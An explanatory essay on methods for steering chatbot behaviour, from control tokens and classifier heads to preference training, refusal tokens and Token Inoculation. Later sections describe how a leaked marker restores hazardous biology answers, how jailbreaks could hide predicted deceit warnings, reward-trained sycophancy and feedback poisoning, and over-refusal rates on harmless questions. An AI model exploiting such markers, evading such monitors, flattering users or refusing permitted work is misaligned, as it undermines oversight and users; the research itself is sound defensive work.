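A developer sets a control token before the chatbot starts its reply, and nothing afterwards checks whether the reply fits the token. Most methods that replaced tokens judge the reply as the chatbot writes it, once it is finished, or during training. In the notation used earlier, a token model learns $P(y \mid x, z)$, while a method that judges replies estimates $P(z \mid x, y)$. Judging seems to be easier for real models, although perfect models of either kind could produce the same replies. Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues (2023) remark in *Learn What NOT to Learn* that detecting toxic text is generally more straightforward than getting a chatbot to avoid it.

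### A classifier that scores every next word

In *DIRECTOR*, Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022) gave a chatbot a second output layer. The usual layer, the language-model head, assigns each word in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The new layer, the classifier head, estimates for each of the same words how likely the text would be to have the desired attribute if that word came next. For a candidate word $w$, the chatbot multiplies the two:

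$$P(w) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{LM}}(w)\,P_{\text{class}}(z \mid w)^{\gamma}.$$

Both probabilities also depend on the conversation and the reply so far, and $Z$ makes the results add up to one. The developer chooses the classifier's weight, $\gamma$. At 0 the chatbot ignores the classifier, and at 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, which describes an ideal control token. Higher values favor the desired trait more strongly than such a token could. Suppose the classifier gives one word a 90% chance of being safe and another 30%. At $\gamma = 1$, the second word's probability falls by a factor of 3 relative to the first, and at $\gamma = 5$ by a factor of $3^5$, or 243. Arora and colleagues used 5 for safety and 1 for contradictions.

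Training alternates between ordinary text, which trains the language-model head, and labelled examples, which train the classifier head. The two heads share the rest of the network. The language-model head isn't trained to generate the labelled bad examples, whereas Baheti and colleagues' token model was also trained on offensive replies.

At each position, a labelled example contains only one next word, so it trains only one of the classifier head's thousands of outputs. In one version, Arora and colleagues added a loss term that pulls all the other outputs towards 0.5, a value that favours neither label.

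For the safety test, they had a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot reply to toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions. For contradictions, they used a dataset in which people had marked whether a reply contradicted something earlier in the conversation. They compared DIRECTOR with three other methods that use a separate classifier. Reranking generates several replies and picks the one that the classifier scores highest. FUDGE rescores the ten likeliest words at every step, and PACER does this and also reranks the finished replies. Other classifiers judged the results:

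| Method | Safe | F1 on ConvAI2 | Seconds per reply | Free of contradiction | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 60.7% | 0.159 | 0.23 | 77.0% | 0.20 |
| Reranking | 74.6% | 0.153 | 0.25 | 87.0% | 0.20 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 0.154 | 1.99 | 88.0% | 7.35 |
| PACER | 73.1% | 0.155 | 3.73 | 91.5% | 7.56 |
| DIRECTOR | 90.3% | 0.156 | 0.32 | 92.1% | 0.19 |
| DIRECTOR, extra loss term | 93.3% | 0.158 | 0.29 | 94.2% | 0.24 |

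DIRECTOR did much better than the alternatives on safety. Reranking can only choose among replies the chatbot has already written, and after an insult all of them may be insults. PACER came close to DIRECTOR on contradictions but took about 40 times as long. These results also show that a chatbot can learn to control how its reply relates to earlier messages, which See and colleagues' relatedness token failed to do. However, DIRECTOR had the advantage of a much stronger starting model and human labels.

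People judged fewer replies safe than the safety classifier did. On a sample of 150 toxic comments, they judged 107 of DIRECTOR's replies safe (71%) and 54 of the plain chatbot's (36%). This gap was about as large as the one measured with the classifier.

Repetition was the other attribute that See and colleagues' tokens couldn't control, because people rarely repeat themselves badly enough to provide examples. Arora and colleagues generated the examples with the model itself, here GPT-2. They used a program to mark every token that belonged to a repeated phrase, then trained the classifier head on those marks. The average number of repeated three-token phrases per output fell from 15.0 to 1.5, with F1 almost unchanged (0.117 to 0.115). The outputs were also about 40% shorter, which accounts for part of the drop, but a version that kept the original length still had only 2.1 repeats. Forbidding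 the model to repeat any three-token phrase did about as well on an overall repetition score.

None of these experiments includes a chatbot with a control token, so they don't show how much better DIRECTOR is than a token trained on the same examples. The Safe token's results come from replies to ordinary Reddit threads, which are much less provocative than the comments used in these experiments. DIRECTOR uses the model's own output as training data, but a developer could also label that output "repetitive" and train a token on it.

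DIRECTOR also has drawbacks. Its replies to abuse tend to be conciliatory and sometimes generic, such as an apology for hurting the user's feelings. Raising $\gamma$ makes the replies safer but steadily lowers F1. Sharing the network between two tasks also slightly worsened the chatbot's perplexity.

### Labels that come after the reply

Facebook's next public chatbot, BlenderBot 2 (2021), kept a safety label but moved it from before the reply to after it. According to ParlAI's *BlenderBot 2.0*, the developers trained the chatbot to end any unsafe reply with a marker meaning "potentially unsafe". This lets the chatbot classify its own replies without a second model, and a program can then replace any reply that has the marker.

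The developers tested BlenderBot 2 with a set of automatic checks that is also part of ParlAI's *Safety Bench*. In the adversarial setting, at least one detection tool flagged 23.3% of the original BlenderBot's replies and 5.0% of BlenderBot 2's. In the non-adversarial setting, the rate fell from 28.3% to 2.2%. BlenderBot 2 also had new training data, a long-term memory and internet search, so the improvement can't be attributed to the marker alone. Its developers still recommended adding a separate safety layer.

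Google's LaMDA, a chatbot with 137 billion parameters, extended the same idea to several attributes. *LaMDA* (2022) describes training examples in which a rating follows the reply, such as "sensible 1" or "unsafe 0". The loss covers only the rating, but the same model also trains on ordinary examples without ratings, so it learns both to write replies and to rate them. Rating a reply takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and the reply, and only has to process the attribute's name and predict one more token.

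When someone sends a message, LaMDA writes several candidate replies and discards those whose predicted safety falls below a threshold. It ranks the rest by

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

and sends the winner. Suppose a plain reply has probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.1, and a livelier one has 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3. Their scores are 3.25 and 3.10, so the plain reply wins. A developer who wanted livelier conversation could change the weights without retraining. With a control token, the developer would have to request "interesting" in advance and accept whatever the model wrote.

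Google's researchers also used the ratings to filter 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data, then fine-tuned LaMDA on the 800,000 that scored well. The table shows the combined effect of the filtered data and the selection of candidates, as judged by crowdworkers. The safety figures come from conversations in which people tried to provoke the chatbot.

| 137B model | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting |
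|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 88.0% | 80.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| With quality and safety fine-tuning | 94.6% | 92.8% | 77.1% | 23.2% |

Fine-tuning LaMDA cut unsafe replies by more than half and made replies more sensible and specific. Increasing model size alone improved safety much less, since the pre-trained model with 2 billion parameters already scored 84.8%. After full fine-tuning, that model reached 93.8%, well above the pre-trained model nearly 70 times its size. The safety training labels came from only 8,000 conversations. *LaMDA* mentions control codes as a known way to reduce bias but doesn't report a comparison with them.

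BlenderBot 3, which Meta released in August 2022, went back to the two-stage design, with a classifier that takes the conversation into account and a list of offensive words as a second check. It uses prewritten messages for self-harm and medical topics such as Covid. Its developers write in *BlenderBot 3* that they chose a classifier over BlenderBot 2's baked-in approach because their evaluations had found it safer without making the chatbot less engaging, and they cite Facebook's 2020 safety study for this.

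BlenderBot 3 still uses control codes, but for a different purpose. One model carries out several steps, such as writing a search query, summarising something to remember and composing the reply, and a code in the input specifies which step to perform. These codes are easier to learn than codes such as "safe" or "calm", because the tasks have obviously different outputs and the labels are never wrong.

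In its announcement of *BlenderBot 3*, Meta also reported feedback from the public demo, where a quarter of participants gave feedback on a total of 260,000 messages. They flagged 0.11% of the replies as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic. Many people don't report offensive replies, and most weren't trying to provoke them, so the 0.11% figure is weak evidence about adversarial use.

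In defence of their own method, Khalatbari and colleagues point out that replacing a bad reply with a change of subject interrupts the natural conversation a chatbot is supposed to provide. They also object that steering the chatbot as it writes is slow or requires a second model in memory. Their method instead fine-tunes the chatbot with a loss that pulls its word probabilities towards those of a model trained on safe text and away from those of a model trained on toxic text. The finished chatbot needs neither model.

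### Training on judgements of the model's own replies

The training examples for most control tokens were replies written by people, which rarely included the mistakes that only chatbots make. Collecting judgements of the chatbot's own replies fills this gap. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers ask chatbots for help with tasks such as finding healthy recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway. The crowdworkers marked each reply as satisfactory or unsatisfactory and explained what was wrong with the unsatisfactory ones. They could also correct a particular step, for example by supplying a better search query. The collection has more than 14,000 conversations.

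The researchers then trained BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, another Meta chatbot with internet search, on different parts of this feedback. The table gives the percentage of replies that crowdworkers marked as good.

| Feedback and method | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Good or bad, reranking | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Good or bad, training on the top-ranked replies | 36.4% | – |
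| Good or bad, DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Written comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Better replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to each step | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to each step, and DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Simple good-or-bad verdicts improved results by about three to six percentage points. Corrections to each step helped more, and combining the two worked best. After training on the top-ranked replies, a basic form of learning from a reward, BlenderBot 2 gave slightly more good replies, but its average rating for whole conversations fell from 3.09 to 2.83 out of 5. The verdicts could also have supplied the labels for "good" and "bad" tokens, but the study doesn't include such tokens.

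OpenAI used human judgements on a larger scale to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how people compared different outputs for the same prompts, some of which customers had submitted to earlier versions. OpenAI turned these preferences into a reward and used reinforcement learning to train the model to produce outputs with higher rewards.

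A common version of this training maximises the average reward $r(x, y)$ minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. When the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the ideal result is

$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; P(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The corresponding formula for a control token has $P(z \mid x, y)$ in place of the exponential. This probability can't exceed 1, so once a reply is certain to get the label, the token can't give it any more weight. The reward has no such limit, and it can be higher for an excellent reply than for an acceptable one.

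In the earlier example of the user whose boss shouted at them, suppose judges give the sympathetic question a reward of 1, the complaint about bosses 0 and the insult −1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The probabilities change from 50%, 30% and 20% to about 92%, 7% and 1%. With the "safe" token, they were 73%, 24% and 3%. A smaller $\beta$ would make the sympathetic question even more likely.

Training on a reward pushes a model hard towards whatever the judges like, which is a weakness when the reward is wrong. If they prefer flattery, as participants in the sycophancy experiments did, the model learns to flatter. Some users also give false feedback on purpose. In a test described in *BlenderBot 3*, a model had an error rate of 4% after standard training on data from helpful users and 31% when half the users were malicious. Removing suspicious users and individual examples reduced this to 12%. A program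 that labels replies for a control token also makes mistakes, but users can't mislead it with false feedback.

### Instructions and examples in the prompt

Plain text could give LaMDA a role it had not been specifically trained to play. Google's researchers made it speak as Mount Everest by starting the conversation with a single greeting in which it introduced itself as the mountain. Crowdworkers judged 91% of its messages consistent with the role, compared with 85% for the pre-trained model given the same greeting, so most of this ability came from pre-training. However, crowdworkers found only 18% of the pre-trained model's messages helpful, compared with 65% of LaMDA's. Smith and colleagues' 217 styles do not include a mountain, and adding one would have meant finding suitable examples and training the model again.

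Written instructions can also combine requirements and attach conditions. See and colleagues' question token had one setting for the whole conversation, so "Ask a question unless the user is upset" would be hard to express with it. Tokens can be combined to some extent, as the three for faithfulness were, but 217 styles make 23,436 possible pairs, and a model will have seen few examples of most of them. An instruction can also describe something nobody has built a classifier for, such as avoiding film spoilers.

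A model doesn't necessarily follow its instructions, but preference training can help. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints in its instructions more reliably than GPT-3. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, brought this kind of training to a public chatbot. In *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) report that preference training and safety filters had both become widespread by 2023. They point out that both methods need new data and more training when users discover a new way to provoke the chatbot.

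Meade and colleagues tried to avoid retraining by putting examples in the prompt. When a user sends a message, a search program picks the ten most similar conversations from 42,000 in ProsocialDialog, where people had written constructive replies to problematic remarks. It places them in the prompt before the current conversation, and the model continues in the same manner. A sexist remark, for example, retrieves conversations with good replies to other sexist remarks. To fix a new problem, a developer would only have to add suitable conversations to the collection.

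They compared this method with three others on OPT-6.7B, an open language model from Meta: further training on safe replies, DIRECTOR, and Self-Debias, which uses what the model has learned about toxic language to steer it away from such language. The prompts came from DiaSafety, a set of messages likely to provoke unsafe replies. In the table, "relevant" is the share of replies that an automatic measure classified as following from the user's message, and "preferred" is the average share of comparisons that a version won against the others, with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

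| Method | Safe | Relevant | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 57.8% | 88.0% | 42.9% |
| Examples in the prompt | 77.6% | 87.0% | 69.1% |
| Training on safe replies | 74.2% | 73.5% | 41.9% |
| Self-Debias | 67.2% | 85.4% | 51.8% |
| DIRECTOR | 79.8% | 72.0% | 43.0% |

Replies generated with the examples were almost as safe as DIRECTOR's and much more relevant. In response to a slur against Chinese people, DIRECTOR only said that the user's opinion was quite wrong, while the version with examples answered the claim itself. Meade and colleagues mention control signals as another approach but don't test them. They also warn against relying heavily on GPT-3.5's evaluations.

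In human comparisons on DiaSafety, a 30-billion-parameter OPT with examples beat BlenderBot 3 of the same size for engagingness by 55% to 22%, with the rest ties. It also won by 62% to 11% for prosocial behaviour, which covers constructive and considerate replies. The researchers tested only the BlenderBot 3 module that writes replies, not the full system as deployed. On ProsocialDialog, annotators strongly preferred OPT with examples for prosocial behaviour but found plain OPT more engaging (46% to 35%), a drawback that doesn't show in the averages. Adding examples also made the replies more alike, and the model has to process ten extra conversations for every message.

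### Which reasons for the change have evidence

The best-supported reason for abandoning safety tokens is that they performed poorly when people provoked the chatbot. Rival methods did better in both Facebook's 2020 study and Baheti and colleagues' experiments. But human judges never rated the Safe token, and the "calm" model in Facebook's study was much smaller than the two-stage one. The reason given for BlenderBot 3's classifier is also about baked-in safety rather than tokens. So although there is good evidence that classifiers worked, the evidence that a well-designed token couldn't have worked is weaker.

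Flexibility is another plausible reason, but the evidence for it is less direct. No experiment described here had developers control the same chatbot with both tokens and instructions to compare how well each produced what they wanted. Ease of use very likely mattered too, because OpenAI's customers could write instructions without access to the model's weights or a labelled dataset, but the studies didn't measure its effect.

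Scale probably contributed by making prompts work better. Xu and colleagues tested OPT-175B, a language model about 65 times the size of BlenderBot 2, without fine-tuning it on their tasks. With only a description of each step, it gave good replies 31.0% of the time. Adding five examples per step raised this to 43.0%, higher than BlenderBot 2 achieved with any single kind of feedback. Fine-tuning still helped, since BlenderBot 3, which was the same size and trained on the corrections, reached 64.8%. But a developer with a model this large could get useful control from a few lines of text, whereas each new control token would have required another round of expensive training.

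A direct comparison of control tokens and preference training would need two copies of the same chatbot and one set of human judgements. One copy would learn from the judgements as rewards. The other would train on all the judged replies, each marked with a token for its rating, and be given the top-rating token at test time. None of the comparisons above does this, because they compare preference-based methods only with untrained models or with one another.

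In such a trial, tokens would have some advantages. They need one ordinary training run, without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. At test time, they add a single word to the input, whereas LaMDA has to write and rate several candidate responses. Khalatbari and colleagues list CTRL among the methods with slow decoding, but the extra token takes almost no time. Developers can also keep control of the token, because a chatbot's interface can prevent users from entering it, whereas anyone can type an instruction that conflicts with the developer's. Preference training builds one standard of behaviour into the weights, so a model that needs to be chatty in one setting and strictly factual in another still needs a way to switch between the two.

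## Control tokens in later language models

After 2022, chatbot builders relied mostly on written instructions and human feedback, but they still used control tokens for narrower tasks. Google included them in PaLM 2, a large language model from 2023. According to the news site Synced (2023), these tokens adjust toxicity at inference time, when the trained model generates text. Google promised "built-in control over toxic generation".

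The method is hard to reproduce. *Dolma* (2024), which reviews how companies prepared their training data, notes that Google used Perspective API to identify toxic text but didn't report the threshold or describe the tokens in enough detail. The threshold matters because a label applied to nearly all text has little effect, which may be why Gehman and colleagues' non-toxic marker did so little.

### SteerLM's scores for a chat assistant

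*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), from NVIDIA, applied conditional training to a general-purpose assistant with 43 billion parameters. It replaced the single invented token with a line of scores in the prompt, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". The seven attributes are quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness, each scored from 0 to 9.

First, a separate model learns to predict the scores people gave to replies in Open Assistant, a public set of 48,800 conversations. This model rescores those replies and also scores 348,600 other conversations that had no scores. A fresh copy of the base model, which becomes the assistant, trains on all of them with each reply's scores in its input. The assistant then generates several replies to each prompt with quality set to 9, the scoring model rates them, and the assistant trains on these replies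 with their scores.

That last step gives the model correctly labelled examples of its own faults, which most dialogue tokens lacked. If the assistant aims for a 9 but gets a 4, the reply becomes a training example of a 4. See and colleagues' repetition token failed partly because human replies contained no examples of such faults.

Dong and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time. GPT-4 scored the replies to 80 prompts, and the table gives each version's total score as a percentage of ChatGPT 3.5's.

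| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on Open Assistant without attribute scores | 79.7% |
| With human attribute scores | 96.2% |
| Plus training on the 3,400 best replies | 98.1% |
| Plus predicted scores in place of human ones | 102.7% |
| Plus the additional conversations | 103.7% |
| Plus training on its own replies | 104.2% |

The attribute scores made by far the largest difference, and training on the assistant's own replies added only half a point. But the first version was trained on good and bad replies alike, and none was trained on the good replies alone, without scores. The closest comparison is Guanaco, a 65-billion-parameter model that was trained on only the top-rated Open Assistant replies and scored 102.4%. Filtering therefore came close to conditional training again, although Guanaco had the advantage of a larger base model.

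GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, and SteerLM's averaged 1,906 characters compared with ChatGPT's 1,193. Twelve volunteers also ranked the replies, giving SteerLM an expected win rate of 59% against ChatGPT, but the confidence intervals of the two models' ratings overlap widely. The preference-trained models in these tests had different base models, so the results don't show whether training with control tokens or with rewards works better given the same human judgements.

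The scores also gave only modest control over toxicity. Dong and colleagues gave SteerLM the opening messages of 100 conversations that had drawn very inappropriate replies from other models, and used Perspective API to rate the toxicity of its answers from 0 to 1. The average rating rose from 0.063 at the lowest toxicity setting, 0, to 0.104 at a setting of 9, compared with 0.066 for ChatGPT. The evidence on humour consists of two prompts. When asked for a joke, SteerLM told one at a humour setting of 9 but claimed not to know any at 6 or below. When asked for a good way to spend a day, it answered "By spending it with you, of course!" at the highest setting.

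*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out one weakness of SteerLM's original training, which does not check whether a reply matches the requested scores. In the revised method, SteerLM 2.0, the trained assistant writes several replies and a scoring model estimates how well each fits the request. The method then trains the assistant towards the distribution of replies that Bayes' rule gives for an ideal control token. The earlier method relied on imitation alone to reach that distribution.

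The recipe may also be fragile. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of SteerLM drifted far from the model it started from and had a very large perplexity, though its training procedure differed from the original. SteerLM can also be misused, because anyone who can set the scores can request toxic or violent replies. Dong and colleagues see legitimate uses for such replies, such as villains in games, and suggest giving most users access to only some of the attributes.

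### Refusal tokens that the model predicts

A developer or user sets SteerLM's scores, as with most dialogue tokens, and the model writes a reply to match. This doesn't work for refusals, because a chatbot with a fixed "refuse" token would refuse everything. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) had the model predict the token instead.

In their training data, every reply begins with one of two tokens, depending on whether it refuses or answers the request. The token is now part of the output, so the model learns to predict it from the conversation as well as to write a reply that fits it. The probability of a reply becomes

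$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z).$$

Only the second factor matters when a developer sets the token. If the model predicts the token instead, the first factor determines how often each token appears, and the developer can adjust that factor while the chatbot is running. For example, in Jain and colleagues' method, the model outputs the refusal token whenever that token's probability exceeds a threshold $T$.

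Suppose a model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.80 after a request to forge a prescription, 0.20 after a question about which shares to buy today, and 0.03 after a question about how to kill a Python process. If the chatbot refuses whenever the probability is above 0.5, it refuses only the first. With a threshold of 0.1 it also refuses the second, and with a threshold of 0.02 it refuses all three. A developer can also add a constant to the token's score before the model picks a token. Adding 4 multiplies the odds of a refusal by about 55, which would raise the probability for the Python question from 3% to 63%.

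Refusals are easier to predict than styles. Smith and colleagues' classifier could infer little about the next style from the previous message, but whether to refuse depends mostly on the request, which the model has already read.

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama 3 8B on ordinary instructions and a dataset called CoCoNot. CoCoNot has about 10,000 refusals in five categories, including unsafe requests, incomplete questions and "humanizing" requests that treat the chatbot as a person. It also has about 1,000 similar requests that the model should answer. One version of the model had a single refusal token, and another had one for each category.

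The test had 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 that it should answer. F1 here measures refusals rather than word overlap, combining the share of the model's refusals that were correct with the share of those 1,000 requests that it refused.

| Version | F1 | Humanizing requests refused | Indeterminate requests refused | Answerable requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No token | 0.918 | 84.0% | 80.4% | 18.2% |
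| One refusal token | 0.940 | 87.8% | 85.8% | 13.3% |
| One refusal token, threshold 0.1 | 0.938 | 93.8% | 88.5% | 22.8% |
| Five refusal tokens | 0.935 | 85.2% | 85.6% | 11.6% |
| Five refusal tokens, threshold 0.1 for two | 0.946 | 90.1% | 93.6% | 11.9% |

Training with a token helped even before anyone adjusted its threshold. Lowering the threshold for the single token increased correct refusals in every category, but the model also refused about 36 more of the 379 requests it should have answered. Lowering the thresholds for only the humanizing and indeterminate categories added about one wrong refusal. However, Jain and colleagues chose those two thresholds using the test questions, so the improvement in F1 from 0.935 to 0.946 may be smaller on new questions.

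The categories also overlap. When the researchers blocked the token for humanizing requests, the model still refused many of them under another category. A request for share tips, for example, might count as humanizing, as unsafe, or as needing current information that the model lacks.

The reply doesn't always match the token. With the single-token model, a judge model classified 97% of the replies after a refusal token as refusals and 86% of those after the other token as answers. In many of the mismatches, the model responded to a humanizing request by saying it had no personal opinions, but then answered the question.

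### Token Inoculation and the missing marker

In Token Inoculation, the token controls access to dangerous knowledge, and ordinary users get the model without the token. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, wanted a model that refuses hazardous biology questions but still answers harmless ones about viruses. They built on inoculation prompting (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025, *Inoculation Prompting*), in which a prompt elicits an unwanted trait during training so that the trait is less likely to appear without the prompt.

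The first stage is continued pretraining on 15,000 documents, a third of them from a collection of hazardous biology texts. In that third, a program places the marker before each sentence whose wording is close enough to a list of laboratory and weapons terms, which is about 40% of the sentences. In the second stage, fine-tuning, the model learns to answer 2,000 hazardous questions when the marker comes directly before the answer, and to refuse 500 of them when there is no marker. It also trains on about 7,000 ordinary examples.

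Training on the same questions with both answers and refusals strongly encourages learning the marker, because nothing else in the question shows which comes next. The examples for Baheti and colleagues' unsuccessful safe token instead paired safe and offensive replies with different conversations.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. The accuracy columns come from multiple-choice tests, and the refusal columns come from a version of the tests in which the model writes its own answer. RMU, an unlearning method, edits a model's weights to remove knowledge.

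| Method | Hazardous questions, accuracy | General and biology questions, accuracy | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless virology questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 87.9% | 30.1% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% | 94.7% | 48.2% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

With Token Inoculation, the model kept most of its general ability but still refused nearly a third of the harmless virology questions. Judge models found potentially usable hazardous detail in 6.9% of its written answers to hazardous questions, compared with 3.5% after refusal training alone and 45.0% for the original model. After RMU, the model mostly gave wrong answers instead of refusing, and 13.8% of its replies still contained such detail.

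Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely if it knows the answers it must withhold. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous fine-tuning examples from 30% to 100%. Models that answered a larger share of hazardous questions correctly with the marker also tended to refuse more selectively without it. The rank correlation across 24 training runs was 0.54, so knowledge seems to help but explains only part of the variation.

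The labels are rough because they depend on wording. In one document, the marker comes before a sentence about how immune cells control Epstein–Barr virus, an ordinary medical topic. Such errors may contribute to the refusals of harmless questions.

The method assumes that the provider keeps the weights private and controls who can use the marker. Lee and colleagues tested what happens if it gets out:

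| Marker | Hazardous questions refused | Hazardous questions, accuracy | Harmless virology questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 10.1% | 25.3% |
| Typed into the question by a user | 88.8% | 8.2% | 38.0% |
| Typed, but split into ordinary tokens | 97.3% | 2.3% | 77.7% |
| Supplied by the provider before the reply | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |

A user who learns the marker and types it doesn't get the hazardous answers, probably because the model learned to respond to the marker only at the start of its own reply. The provider's software writes that part of the input, and if someone can insert the marker there, the hazardous answers return in full. Lee and colleagues advise providers to keep the marker out of anything users can send and to treat the method as one of several layers of protection. They don't claim that it protects against someone who has the model's weights.

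### Who sets the token and when the model learns it

| System | Who sets the token | When the model learns it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue tokens, 2018–2022 | Developer, usually for a whole conversation | Mostly fine-tuning | Style, safety, questions and other properties of the reply |
| PaLM 2 | Whoever runs the model | Pretraining | Toxicity |
| SteerLM | Developer or user | Fine-tuning | Seven scored attributes |
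| Refusal tokens | The model, with a threshold set by the developer | Fine-tuning | Whether to answer |
| Token Inoculation | Provider, who normally leaves it out | Continued pretraining and fine-tuning | Access to hazardous answers |

SteerLM is closest to the original idea. Refusal tokens and Token Inoculation control a decision that a chatbot has to make separately for each message, which a fixed Safe token couldn't control.

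Lee and colleagues' results suggest that learning the token earlier helps. When they used the marker only in fine-tuning, and not also in continued pretraining, accuracy on hazardous questions was 36.9% instead of 17.9%, and accuracy on harmless virology questions was slightly higher (50.4% against 48.2%). They haven't tested a marker that is present from the start of pretraining.

When a model learns its control labels early in training, a developer who later needs a new label has to restart training, as Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Steerable by Design*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with 844 controls instead of a handful. The controls come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks another model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. A developer can describe the desired behaviour in a sentence, and a program translates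 it into settings for the controls.

### Predicted tags as a warning signal

A token that the model predicts can also reveal what it is likely to do next. The forum post *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* builds on a 2023 paper by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues, who labelled pretraining text as good or bad and prevented the finished model from producing the "bad" tag. The post proposes more specific tags, such as one for deceit. Before each word, a program would record the probability that the model assigned to the deceit tag, then set it to zero to block the tag. A sudden rise in the recorded probability would warn the developer that the model was close to writing something deceitful, perhaps because a user had manipulated it.

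*Safety Pretraining* (2025) scatters a harmfulness tag through unsafe passages in the pretraining data. During generation, a modified beam search drops partial replies if the tag is likely to come next. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to output a "red flag" token whenever it is producing harmful content or is about to. BlenderBot 2 used a similar marker for unsafe replies, but only at the end of the reply.

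Jain and colleagues found an average gap of 0.27 between the predicted probability of a refusal and how often the model refused, and a simple correction reduced it only to 0.23. A threshold on this probability can still provide a warning if riskier requests get higher values, but a reading of 0.6 shouldn't be taken to mean a 60% chance of refusal. Token Inoculation can't provide such a warning because the model is never trained to predict the marker.

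The strongest objection in the discussion below the post is that if a model has precise tags for bad behaviour, a bug or a leak of the weights could let someone use them to turn that behaviour on. The post's author agrees that publishing the weights of a model with a "criminality" tag would be unwise, and suggests first training a copy in which the behaviour is permanently off. Lee and colleagues' results show that the concern is realistic, since one marker in the right place restored the hazardous answers. Leaked weights are dangerous even without such a marker, because further fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, but using a marker takes far less effort.

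The author also concedes that skilled jailbreaks would be hard to stop. A predicted tag depends on the conversation, so a user who writes part of it can influence the prediction and possibly hide the warning. Castillo and colleagues address this by giving the controls a separate input that the text can't alter. They report that these controls resisted adversarial prompts better than prompting or adjusting activations did in comparable open models. But when nobody sets the controls, their model predicts them from the text, and anyone with the weights could also set them.
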